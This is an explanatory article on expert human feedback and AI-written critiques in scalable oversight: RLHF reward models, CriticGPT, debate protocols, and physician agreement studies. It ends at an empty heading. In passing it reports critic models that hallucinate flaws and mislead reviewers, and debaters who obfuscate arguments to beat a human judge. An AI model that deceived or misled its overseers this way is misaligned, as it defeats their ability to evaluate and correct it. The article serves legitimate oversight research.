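# Expert annotators and AI-written critiques in human feedback for specialised work

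## What expert feedback and critique assistance are

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rely on people to tell good answers from bad ones. Almost anyone can do this for everyday requests. But a program that guards confidential files, or advice about a sick child, can read well and still contain a mistake that only a programmer or a physician would notice. Developers therefore hire expert annotators, people with professional training in a field, to judge, correct or write model outputs in that field. Some developers also show the annotator a critique, a written comment that points to a specific alleged flaw in an answer. When a second language model, the critic model, writes the critique, this is called critique assistance. It is part of scalable oversight, a wider line of research into helping people evaluate outputs that they could not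 evaluate reliably unaided.

### From a verdict to a training signal

Developers use human judgments to train a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model generates several answers to a prompt, such as a request for a short program, and an annotator ranks them or picks the better of two. After collecting many of these judgments, engineers use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly a person would rate an answer to a given prompt. The first model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes this process at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

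In the usual formulation, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the scores of the two answers. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when a is 2 higher than b. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the collected verdicts as probable as possible.

Random slips do little damage here. Suppose that 1,000 annotators compare a secure program with an insecure one, and each has a one-in-five chance of choosing wrongly through haste. About 800 will choose the secure program, and its fitted score will be higher by roughly 1.4. If instead four in five annotators choose the insecure program because it is tidier and they do not know about its weakness, it will lead by the same 1.4. Collecting more verdicts from the same kind of annotator would only make this estimate more precise, and nothing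 in the data would show that it is wrong.

Training then amplifies the error. If tidy code with a hidden weakness scores well, the model produces more of it, including in reply to prompts that no annotator has seen. McAleese and colleagues warn that strong optimisation against systematic flaws in human evaluation could produce dangerous models. Developers hire specialists to try to reduce the range of flaws that nearly every judge overlooks. But OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a plain-language summary of the same research, says that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its remaining mistakes become subtler and harder for the people comparing its answers to spot.

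### Four forms of expert feedback

A programmer might ask a model for a function that opens files only from one permitted directory, and a parent might ask whether a child with a fever should see a doctor. An expert can respond to the model's answers in four ways.

The simplest form of expert feedback is a comparison of AI outputs. A software engineer picks the better of two functions, or a physician ranks several replies to a parent. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), an article on an essay by the Yale researcher Julián Posada, describes cardiologists who invent complex cardiac scenarios, review AI-written reports and rank the system's answers. A ranking is quick to give but leaves out the reason, so an engineer who prefers a function for its security and one who prefers it for its layout produce identical data.

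Grading against a rubric restores some of the reasons behind a judgement. A rubric is a list of criteria, each marked met or not met. For the function, one criterion might be that it rejects a path outside the directory; for the fever, that the reply includes a question about the child's age. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Gold's early 2026 report for CNN, describes how this works at Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. Specialists draw up the rubric after consulting others in their field, and the graded responses are used to train the model to earn good grades. The weak point is coverage, since the model loses no marks for a flaw that no criterion mentions.

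An expert can also correct the answer, as when the engineer replaces the faulty line or the physician rewrites the advice. Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, told Gold that she steps in when a reply could mislead or alarm a patient, or is not quite safe, and writes an accurate, usable version. The corrected text gives the developer an example of what the model should have written.

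Finally, the expert can write a critique. The engineer marks a line and explains which input breaks it. The physician notes that the reply tells the parent to wait without asking the child's age, although a fever in a newborn needs prompt attention. A critique requires the most explanation of the four forms, and it gives a second person a specific claim to check.

Large projects divide this work among many people. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes a school social worker in Florida whose team of 40 uses fictional family cases to write tasks for a model, while another team reviews the answers. She says hundreds of people work on the project. A reviewer may therefore never have spoken to the person who devised the case.

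### Who the experts are and how they work

Most of these experts work through intermediaries. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) named Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing as firms that recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors to help AI laboratories. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Gold that software engineers are most in demand, followed by specialists in finance, medicine and law. Figures for the size of the industry come mainly from the companies themselves. Mercor says it pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, and The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times report, says there are 30,000 of them. Foody claims a network of over 100,000 experts, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*.

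Applicants to Mercor first have a video interview with an AI system, according to *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a Wall Street Journal report in Mint. Bianet, a Turkish news site, reports that the company claims to accept 1% to 2% of them. Prolific, a British platform, asks lawyers to have verifiable professional experience and take a test of 10 to 15 minutes. Such screening can establish that a person has the training, but a low acceptance rate is poor evidence of how many flaws that person will find in a model's answers.

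Advertised pay for expert annotators is high. Recruiters have offered up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to physicists and $120 to software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Mercor reports that it pays $111 an hour on average, with $110 to $250 for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers, compared with about $31 for AI trainers in general, a figure it compiled from job sites. Pay varies with place and language as well as skill. Scale AI's platform Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for physicians in the United States and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines, according to Infobae. Many of these figures are the maximum rates in job advertisements, and actual earnings depend on how many tasks people get.

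Annotators have less time than their hourly rates suggest. El Cronista describes a hospital paediatrician who works 50 to 60 hours a week on night shifts and adds about ten hours for Mercor on her days off. A communications specialist told Bianet that her client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over, while the grading rubrics kept changing. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 platform workers, and Infobae reports that nearly all described growing demands, less time per task and falling pay. On Outlier, workers could earn a bonus of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, according to a researcher quoted in Reuters' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. Someone working all 24 hours would have about seven minutes per task.

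These accounts come from people who agreed to talk to reporters and researchers, and Outlier's roughly 900,000 freelancers do many kinds of work, so the bonus may have applied to short and easy tasks. A lawsuit also accuses Mercor of wrongly classifying doctors, lawyers and engineers as independent contractors, and Scale AI and its co-defendants have agreed to pay $12.5 million over claims of unpaid wages and expenses while denying that they broke the law. This evidence doesn't measure how accurate hurried verdicts are, but it does bear on how far research results apply to ordinary annotation. The contractors whom McAleese and colleagues studied took a median of about fifty minutes to write one critique of a piece of code, and they could run the code and consult manuals.

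Haste also tempts annotators to use AI for their critiques. Mercor monitors its contractors with time-tracking software, and a spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught some of them using AI to critique the AI. If nobody catches this, the developer trains its model on AI feedback that it paid for as expert judgment.

### Critique assistance in one example

Open use of a critic model is different, because the annotator knows where the comment came from and remains responsible for the verdict. McAleese and colleagues illustrate it with the file-opening task. The prompt asks for a function in the programming language Python that opens the file at a given path and refuses anything outside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's answer converts the path to its absolute form, the full address from the top of the file system, and then tests whether that address starts with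 the string "/safedir". If so, the function opens the file. Four requests show how the test behaves:

| Requested path | Absolute form | Starts with "/safedir"? | Inside the directory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| /safedir/report.txt | /safedir/report.txt | yes | yes |
| /etc/passwd | /etc/passwd | no | no |
| /safedir/../etc/passwd | /etc/passwd | no | no |
| /safedir_old/keys.txt | /safedir_old/keys.txt | yes | no |

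The function handles the first three correctly. The third uses a familiar trick, two dots meaning "go up one level", and the code looks careful because it blocks this. But the function wrongly accepts the fourth. "/safedir_old" is a separate directory that begins with the same eight characters, and the function compares characters without checking where the directory's name ends.

CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic model, attached a comment to the faulty line. The comment describes the check as insecure, lists two ways around it (similarly named directories and symlinks, which are entries that redirect to another location), and recommends the function commonpath, which compares whole directory names. With this comment, a reviewer only has to try a similar name and see the check fail, instead of having to think up the example in the fourth row of the table. The reviewer still has to think, because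 commonpath solves the problem of similar names but does not follow symlinks, so a link inside "/safedir" that leads elsewhere would still pass the check.

The same critique also listed two other issues: the function opens files only for reading, and its error messages might reveal internal details. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the model overstated these issues. A true but trivial complaint is a nitpick. A hallucinated problem, which is a flaw that a critique reports but that does not exist, is worse. McAleese and colleagues state that at least one of CriticGPT's comments on another sample, a program for encrypting text, is hallucinated, but they do not identify which. To find out, a reader has to understand the encryption library, which is the kind of knowledge the critique was supposed to supply.

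Reviewers and critic models can be judged by their recall, which is the share of real flaws they find, and their precision, which is the share of their claims that are true. Suppose an answer contains four real flaws and a critique makes six claims, of which three identify real flaws, one is a nitpick and two are hallucinated. Recall is three out of four, or 75%. Precision is four out of six, or 67%, because a nitpick is true even though it wastes the reader's time. Improving one measure tends to worsen the other. McAleese and colleagues found that a critique with more claims is more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include something spurious.

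To calculate recall, researchers need to know which flaws are there. They can insert errors into an answer on purpose (planted errors), or collect errors that a model or an author made without being asked to and that somebody later noticed (natural errors). In OpenAI's data, the planted bugs were on average more severe and harder to catch than the natural ones, which is unsurprising because an annotator had already caught every natural bug in the set. High recall on planted errors may not carry over to the mistakes that models really make, while recall on known natural errors does not show how many others have gone unnoticed.

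### Two questions for the evidence

To find out whether experts judge correctly when they work alone, researchers have to compare their verdicts with something more reliable than another expert's opinion, such as a test that runs the code or an error the researchers planted. Many fields have no such standard readily available, and specialists often disagree with one another.

To test whether critiques help experts judge better, researchers must have similar experts review the same answers with and without critiques, and count the correct judgments that experts abandon as well as the flaws they newly find. A critic model that catches more bugs than people do may not improve their judgments, because the annotator gives the verdict and may dismiss a true comment or believe a false one. OpenAI reports that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing hallucinated problems, and acknowledges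 that an extremely complex answer may be too hard to evaluate even for an expert with a model's help.

The harm from AI critiques should be measured as carefully as the benefit, also because critics may introduce new biases while removing some human ones, as McAleese and colleagues point out. Many mistakes cancel out when a large group of annotators work separately, but if they all read comments from the same critic model, a false comment can push their verdicts in one direction, and the reward model will learn the shared mistake.

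## The theoretical case: when checking a critique is easier than judging an answer

The case for critique assistance assumes that judging the assistance is simpler than judging the answer itself. This was the key assumption of *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), an early OpenAI paper on AI critiques. For example, a reviewer of the file-opening function has to search all of it for a weakness that may not exist, but with CriticGPT's comment, she only has to test one line. If the assumption holds, an expert can reliably judge some answers that she could not have judged alone, because a model has done the searching.

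### Searching for a flaw and confirming one

Computer science has a precise version of this difference. In a puzzle called 3-SAT, the task might be to set 300 switches so that they meet 1,000 conditions, each of the form "switch 4 is on, or switch 17 is off, or switch 90 is on". Finding a setting that meets every condition can take an extremely long search. Checking a proposed setting takes at most 1,000 quick tests, and checking the complaint that it violates condition 612 takes one. Saunders and colleagues trained models on small 3-SAT puzzles, in which a critique names one violated condition. 3-SAT belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that many of these problems cannot be solved quickly.

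*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses such classes to rank methods of supervising a model. If people demonstrate the right answers and the model imitates them, it learns only what they can work out themselves. If they judge its answers instead, as in RLHF, it can learn to solve problems that they cannot, provided that they can check the solutions. Critiques extend this to solutions that people cannot check unaided. An answer x is then good if, for every objection y, a person who considers both still accepts x. A critic model looks for the strongest objection, so the person does not have to consider them all. Irving and colleagues stress that this is only an analogy. Unlike the algorithms in the theory, a physician makes errors and has no guaranteed running time.

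Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* what a field of work needs for this to succeed. They call a field "witness-admitting" if wrong answers have witnesses, which are objects that prove an error and that a person can check by reading only a short excerpt of the answer. A failing test case is a witness against a program, and a counterexample is one against a mathematical claim. Even when no one available can confirm that an entire 50-page proof is valid, someone can often check whether one step follows from the previous one.

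*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this difference directly on research-level mathematics. The same language model judged whole proofs and, separately, whether a single proposed error was real and serious enough to invalidate a proof. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.68 on whole proofs and 0.90 on proposed errors, where guessing scores 0.5. A system that proposed errors and then checked each one rejected 58% of the invalid proofs while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. Under the same limit, repeated votes on whole proofs rejected 36% of the invalid proofs. The two AUROC figures come from different sets of items. Because the judge was a model, the results are more direct evidence about automated checking than about human experts.

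### Four conditions

The argument needs four things to be true of a flaw and of the people and models dealing with it.

First, it must be possible to point to the flaw. Saunders and colleagues observe that people easily tell cats from dogs but may be unable to explain why a particular photo of a cat does not show a dog. Similarly, a physician might find a reply to a parent too reassuring overall, even though she could defend each sentence in it. Marro and colleagues exclude subjective evaluation from their witness-admitting fields, as well as existence claims proved without constructing an example.

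The critic model must also detect the flaw and report it. This can fail when the critic and the model that wrote the answer lack the same knowledge. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using AI for economic theory, warns that a flawed lemma would go undetected if both the proposing and the verifying model accepted it. A critic may also recognise that an answer is bad without stating why, a gap that Saunders and colleagues measured in their experiments. However, a critic may be able to describe flaws that people do not yet know about. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security weakness that nobody has discovered. Human labels could not teach a model to recognise code with this weakness, but a critic might still describe it if it could predict that a programmer would be able to confirm it.

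The expert has to be able to verify what the critic reports. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), an essay on handing research work to AI, points out that checking whether a statistical analysis suits the data takes the same knowledge as choosing the analysis. A biologist who could not have picked the right test gains little from a comment that the model picked the wrong one. The essay also argues that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more effort than writing it, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the author's logic. It does not measure this effort, and a comment that names the faulty line would remove some of it. But some critiques lead only to further hard questions. In an example from Saunders and colleagues, judging a plan to solve climate change may raise complex economic questions, which depend on predictions about the climate.

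Finally, false critiques must not persuade the expert. Suppose a reply gives the correct dose of paracetamol for a child's weight, and the critic claims that the dose exceeds the safe maximum. A tired physician without a reference table may believe the critic and lower the dose. Marro and colleagues exclude this problem by definition, because they require a verifier who never accepts an invalid witness. Saunders and colleagues concede that misleading critiques of good answers may be indistinguishable from good critiques of poor ones. Experiments have to measure how often experts accept false critiques.

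One confirmed error is enough to show that an answer is flawed. But even a critic that meets all these conditions for the flaws it reports cannot prove an answer sound by finding nothing, because no single observation rules out every flaw. Marro and colleagues therefore define correctness relative to a particular set of critics, a particular verifier and a fixed budget, and accept that a stronger critic might overturn the verdict. When a critic raises no objections, that is still some evidence that the answer is sound, and its strength depends on how many flaws the critic usually finds and how often it objects to sound answers.

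### Debate: letting a second model answer the critique

Irving and colleagues noticed that a critique can itself have flaws, and that another model can point these out. In debate, two models take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which has given the most true and useful information. Each model's reward depends on winning. In the paracetamol example, the opposing model would cite the dosing table, and the physician would check one entry instead of relying on memory. The method depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical question in any given setting.

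A debate can be short because each reply disputes one point and drops the rest. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The reviewing model claims that a function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The coding model traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewing model then disputes one step, a call to a software library, and the coding model cites the library's documentation. The reviewing model replies that the installed version differs from the one in the documentation. The human judge now only has to look up a version number. In the mathematical analogue, debate between perfect players lets a judge with limited computing power decide every problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be far larger than NP. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026)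 proves that the amount of transcript such a judge must inspect need only grow with the logarithm of the problem's size.

However, a dishonest debater can exploit the selection of points by breaking an easy question into subclaims so hard that its opponent cannot find the false one, even when both know that a flaw exists somewhere. This obfuscated arguments problem arose in earlier debate experiments as well as in theory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by having the opponent assign a probability to each subclaim. The first debater must then show that a specific probability is too high or too low, and loses if it cannot. This defeats obfuscation but also makes some correct arguments fail. For example, if a valid proof has 100 necessary steps and the opponent is 99% sure of each and treats them as independent, it gives the whole proof a probability of only 37%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues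 therefore guarantee success only for honest arguments that survive small changes in these probabilities. Three of them later found and corrected an error in how an earlier version of their main theorem defined this requirement.

Evidence from people is encouraging but modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while random guessing would score 50%. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, which resembles a critique that nobody answers. The judges were not specialists in the subjects.

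### A worked model of assisted review

An invented example shows how the conditions combine. An expert working alone finds 40% of flaws. A critic model identifies 70%, and the expert accepts 90% of its correct points, so the critic's comments alone would lead the expert to detect 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of flaws. The expert working alone therefore misses 60%, and the critic's comments fail to expose 37%. If the two find flaws independently, together they miss 0.6 × 0.37, or about 22%, so assisted recall is about 78%.

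Independence is a strong assumption. Let b be the share of flaws that both the expert, working alone, and the critic would find. The critic then adds 0.7 − b, and assisted recall is 0.4 + 0.9 × (0.7 − b). Under independence, b is 0.28, which gives 78% again. If the critic names every flaw the expert would have found anyway, b is 0.4 and recall falls to 67%. If the critic names every flaw the expert misses, b is 0.1 and recall reaches 94%. The critic's recall when tested alone is the same in all three cases, so we cannot predict from that figure how much it will help.

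Some overlap is likely because certain flaws are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the flaws are easy, and the expert finds 70% of these while the critic names all of them. Of the hard half, the expert finds 10% and the critic names 40%. The averages are still 40% for the expert and 70% for the critic, but assisted recall is now about 70% overall and only 42% for the hard flaws.

*Theoria* (2026) measures how often automated checkers fail on the same problems. It compares its own method of verifying reasoning with two AI judges that assess a solution as a whole. For each pair of methods, it divides the number of problems on which both were wrong by the number on which at least one was. The ratios lie between 0.14 and 0.36, and *Theoria* concludes that the methods fail on largely different problems. But each method was wrong on only about 9% of the answers it accepted, and at that rate independent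 errors would give a ratio of roughly 0.05, so the errors coincide more often than they would by chance. The errors involve only 15 problems, and none of the checkers was a human expert.

The 78% is optimistic for two further reasons. The expert may accept fewer true points about flaws she would have missed, since she would probably have missed some of them for lack of knowledge. If she accepts only 60% of those points, recall under independence is about 65%. She may also search less carefully with a critic's help. If her own detection rate drops from 40% to 20% while she still accepts 90% of true points, recall is about 70%.

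The critic's false claims can also lead the expert to mark down sound answers. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers contain one flaw each and the other 900 are sound. The critic makes a false claim about half of the sound answers, and the expert accepts 20% of these claims. With the critic's help, she marks down about 78 flawed answers and 450 × 0.2 = 90 sound ones, so more than half of the answers she marks down are sound. If she would never mark down a sound answer on her own, she makes 60 wrong verdicts without the critic, all of them missed flaws, and about 112 with it, even though she catches almost twice as many flaws.

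The outcome depends heavily on prevalence, the share of answers that are flawed. With every other number unchanged, the model gives:

| Flawed answers per 1,000 | Flawed answers marked down | Sound answers marked down | Wrong verdicts, expert alone | Wrong verdicts, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 6 | 101 |
| 100 | 78 | 90 | 60 | 112 |
| 500 | 389 | 50 | 300 | 161 |

Assistance reduces the number of wrong verdicts only if more than about 21% of answers are flawed. Simply counting wrong verdicts treats missed flaws and false alarms as equally bad, which is often wrong because a missed security hole can do far more harm than an unfair mark. If 10% of answers are flawed, the critic is worth using when a missed flaw does at least 2.4 times as much harm as a false alarm. As models improve and flaws become rarer, the same critic produces more false alarms for each flaw it finds,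 so developers need to lower its rate of false claims or help experts reject them.

Prevalence also affects how likely an answer is to be flawed when the critic reports no flaw. With 100 flawed answers in 1,000, the critic reports no flaw in 30 flawed and 450 sound ones, so the probability that such an answer is flawed falls from 10% to about 6%. If half of all answers are flawed, that probability is still 37.5%.

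Prevalence matters in a different way when valid answers are the rare ones, as in attempts to solve open research problems. Nie and colleagues calculate that, after automated filtering, an expert must read 1 + (1 − p)(1 − t) / (p(1 − f)) answers for each valid one, where p is the share of answers that are valid before filtering, t the share of invalid answers that the filter removes and f the share of valid answers that it wrongly removes. With t = 80% and f = 5%, she must read about three answers per valid one if 10% are valid before filtering, but about 22 if only 1% are.

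More effort helps less when the expert and the critic miss the same flaws. Of the 22 flaws that survive in the 1,000-answer example, about 18 went unnoticed by both, and the expert wrongly dismissed the other four after the critic pointed them out. A second expert could catch some of the 18, but only if she notices different things. Nie and colleagues saw a similar limit in their model's votes on whole proofs. Extra votes at first increased the share of invalid proofs that they could reject, but the gain then levelled off. Flaws that always escape detection are also systematic, and RLHF amplifies systematic flaws.

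### Tasks that no single specialist can judge

The worked model assumes an expert who can check most of the critic's points, but some questions cross so many fields that no such person exists. A patient's symptoms might fit a disease of the heart, the nerves or the digestive system, and a cardiologist may be able only to rule out the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes collecting such verdicts to estimate how often a model is right, even when nobody knows the full set of correct answers.

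The procedure applies to multiple-choice questions with K options, each in a different specialist's field. For every question, the organiser picks one specialist uniformly at random and asks whether the option in that person's field is correct. A "yes" identifies the right answer, while a "no" rules out only that option.

To see how a "no" helps, let A be the model's accuracy and q the frequency with which it picks the option the specialist rejected. Because the rejected option is wrong, the model can pick it only when its answer is wrong. In that case, it does so with probability 1/(K − 1), because the rejected option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong options, whichever one the model chose. Therefore q = (1 − A)/(K − 1), which gives A = 1 − (K − 1)q. This holds for any pattern of model mistakes, as long as the rejected option is chosen uniformly from the wrong ones.

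Suppose there are 1,250 questions with five options each. On average, specialists confirm the correct option in 250 cases and reject a wrong one in 1,000. If the model picked the rejected option in 60 of those 1,000 cases, q is 0.06 and the model's estimated accuracy is 1 − 4 × 0.06 = 76%. The 60 matches correspond to about 240 mistakes. The estimate has a standard error of about three percentage points, compared with 1.4 points if all 1,000 correct answers were known. Yin and colleagues derive a formula showing that matching the precision of ordinary labels takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many rejections, or about five times as many here. The 250 confirmed answers provide a second estimate, and combining the two reduces the standard error to about two points.

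The uniformity assumption fails if specialists choose which option to reject. If they always reject the most tempting wrong answer, and the model picks that answer in 120 of its 240 mistakes, the formula gives an accuracy of 52% instead of 76%. If they instead reject the most absurd option, which the model picks in only 12 of its mistakes, the formula gives 95%. A similar bias arises if no specialist is available for some of the options, or if people answer only when they feel sure.

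Wrong rejections lower the estimate even when the organiser assigns the options at random. If specialists mistakenly reject the correct option in 25 of the 250 cases where they should have confirmed it, and the model answered 19 of those 25 questions correctly, the estimate falls to about 69%. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that biased answers, uncertain answers and overlapping fields are practical problems, and refer to existing statistical methods for dealing with them.

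They tested the method on existing question sets, including medical abstracts sorted by type of disease and Japanese financial reports sorted by industry. On the abstracts, the estimate from rejections was 68.8%, compared with 70.4% from ordinary labels. The estimate was much less stable on the financial reports, which have 16 options and which the model usually got wrong. In each test, a program generated the rejections from known correct answers, so the results confirm the arithmetic but don't show how reliably a cardiologist can rule out heart disease.

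The method also needs a fixed list of options. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended work could take this form, for instance when engineers responsible for different parts of a product each say whether a bug comes from their part. The estimate describes the model's average performance, which is enough to choose between two versions of a system but not to correct individual answers. In the example with 1,000 rejections, the specialists expose 60 wrong answers, and nothing distinguishes the other 180 wrong answers from the correct ones.

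## Measurements of expert agreement and expert performance

When no test can show whether an expert is right, researchers often ask two or more experts to judge the same item independently and count how often they agree. This inter-rater agreement indicates how noisy the data for a reward model will be, but experts can agree and all be wrong. Fewer studies measure performance more directly, by having experts answer questions themselves and scoring the answers.

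### Where physicians disagree

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is a collection of health conversations with rubrics for grading a model's replies. To test the grading, OpenAI had several physicians judge the same replies. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. Each verdict records whether a reply meets one of 34 criteria on matters such as seeking missing information or referring emergencies. A case is one combination of conversation, reply and criterion. Of the 29,511 cases, 94.1% had two graders and the rest had three to five. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

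To test whether physicians disagree because some are stricter than others, Borgohain and Mariathas coded each verdict as 1 (met) or 0 (not met) and divided the variance into three parts. Differences between physicians account for only 2.4%. Differences between criteria account for 15.8%, because replies meet some criteria more often than others. The remaining 81.8% is residual variance, which neither explains.

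Other checks suggest that the choice of physician matters little. Excluding the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed reliably in how much disagreement their cases caused. Disagreement was not detectably lower when physicians graded within their own specialty, but this is a weak test because Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer physicians' specialties from the cases they graded.

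They attribute the residual to two kinds of noise. A physician may react to a particular case in her own way, or she may judge the same case differently on another day. They cannot separate the two in the HealthBench data because no physician graded a case twice. In an older study they cite, pathologists who looked again at breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

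Physicians mostly agree about clearly good and clearly bad replies and disagree more often about borderline ones. Disagreement was 1.9% where nearly all verdicts were favourable and 38.5% where fewer than half were. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because when two graders produce a pass rate of 50%, one must have passed the reply and the other failed it. When Borgohain and Mariathas estimated a reply's quality without using the verdict in question, the pattern remained but explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

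The study also tested whether physicians disagree because medicine itself is uncertain. In a separate group process, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the user had left out information or phrased the question ambiguously, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty (odds ratio about 2.55, 95% interval 2.13 to 3.06). Where the only uncertainty was medical, so that no further detail from the user would have resolved it, they disagreed on 13.4% of cases (odds ratio 1.01, 95% interval 0.82 to 1.25).

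This result is useful for designing annotation tasks, because a developer can supply a missing age or medication list but cannot settle an open medical question. The gain is probably modest, however, since the labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. The comparison also does not hold the criterion constant, and vague questions may have criteria that are harder to apply. Disagreement was highest, at 30.0%, for criteria about seeking context, where a grader has to decide whether the reply should have asked for more information before giving advice.

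### Agreement beyond chance

Some agreement would occur even if nobody read the replies. The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. Two graders who each chose "met" at random 77% of the time would agree on 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%, of the cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Here it is (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or about 0.36. The figure is approximate because some cases have more than two graders, and one dissenting vote among five counts as disagreement on the whole case.

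The 81.8% residual includes real differences between replies that all graders recognise, because the model that Borgohain and Mariathas fitted has no term for the individual case. Kappa can be used to estimate their share of the residual. With two graders per case, it roughly equals the share of variance from differences on which they agree, here 36%. Criteria account for 16 of these percentage points, and the other 20 or so are in the residual. The rest of the residual, about 60 points or three quarters of it, is disagreement.

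If the disagreements are independent from one physician to the next, the Spearman–Brown formula for pooled ratings predicts that the average verdict of five physicians would have a reliability of about 0.74, compared with 0.36 for one. Paying for several verdicts on each reply should therefore improve consistency more than replacing the strictest or most lenient physicians.

Kappa depends heavily on the pass rate. If the physicians had marked half the criteria as met, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 77.5% agreement would give a kappa of 0.55. As models improve and most replies pass, kappa can fall even if physicians grade just as carefully.

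### Why agreement ranges from 71% to 99.8%

*GDPval*, an OpenAI study (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering design. Experts from the same occupation ranked unlabelled work by models and human professionals, and they agreed 71% of the time. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so haste probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The graders also considered style, layout and relevance, which two competent professionals can weigh differently without either being wrong.

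The graders may sometimes have guessed which system had produced the work, because Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files but did not change the style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Experts who share a prejudice about a model could then agree more often without judging its work any better. Graders could also declare a tie. Without ties, and if each side won half of the comparisons, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be about 0.42, slightly higher than the kappa for HealthBench, although the raw agreement is lower.

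*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups of physicians in China, one of 90 physicians, 80 of them residents, and one of 45 mostly more senior physicians. Both groups graded 11 models' answers to the same 250 cases, using 30 criteria per case, which produced 82,500 pairs of verdicts. The paper measured agreement with macro-F1, which treats one group's verdicts as the reference, combines precision and recall into one score for "met" and another for "not met", and averages the two. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 across models, with a mean of 0.772. In HealthBench, the same measure ranges from 0.57 to 0.73 across themes.

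Each group marked about half of the criteria as met, so macro-F1 is close to plain agreement. The physicians therefore agreed on roughly 77% of verdicts, almost the same as in HealthBench, but kappa is higher, at about 0.54, because chance agreement is lower. Agreement was weakest on answers by Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Some of these answers were broadly plausible but only implied an emergency threshold, a limit on a medication or a follow-up plan, so the graders had to decide whether a hint was enough.

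*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark of 200 tasks from Google DeepMind that require people or models to work with drawings, scans, charts and other files. For 50 of these tasks, three experts independently graded a model's work against a rubric, without knowing which model had produced it. Their pairwise agreement was 99.8%.

| Study | What the expert decides | Agreement | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
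|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which piece of work is better | 71% | about 50% | about 0.42 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Whether an answer meets a criterion, often specific to the case | about 77% | about 50% | about 0.54 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether a reply meets one of 34 general criteria | 77.5% | about 65% | about 0.36 |
| Singh and colleagues | Whether a file contains a stated value or feature | 99.8% | about 58% | 0.996 |

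The main difference is how much the expert still has to decide. In GDPval, each expert has to decide which qualities matter and how to trade them off. An MKA criterion specifies the expected value, the tolerance or the required feature, so a grader can confirm that a workbook has two sheets, or that a total matches the stated figure, without deciding whether the workbook would help a manager. Singh and colleagues therefore expected near-unanimity. They studied only criteria weighted at least 3 out of 5, so the result may not hold for minor formatting checks.

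In the HealthBench analysis, the choice of criterion accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, which seems to contradict this explanation. However, the analysis compared 34 criteria of a broadly similar kind. A group of three language models classified about 70% of the criterion texts as normative rather than factual or procedural. Replacing such criteria with numerical checks might affect disagreement a great deal, even though small changes in their wording may have little effect.

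### What objective checks leave out

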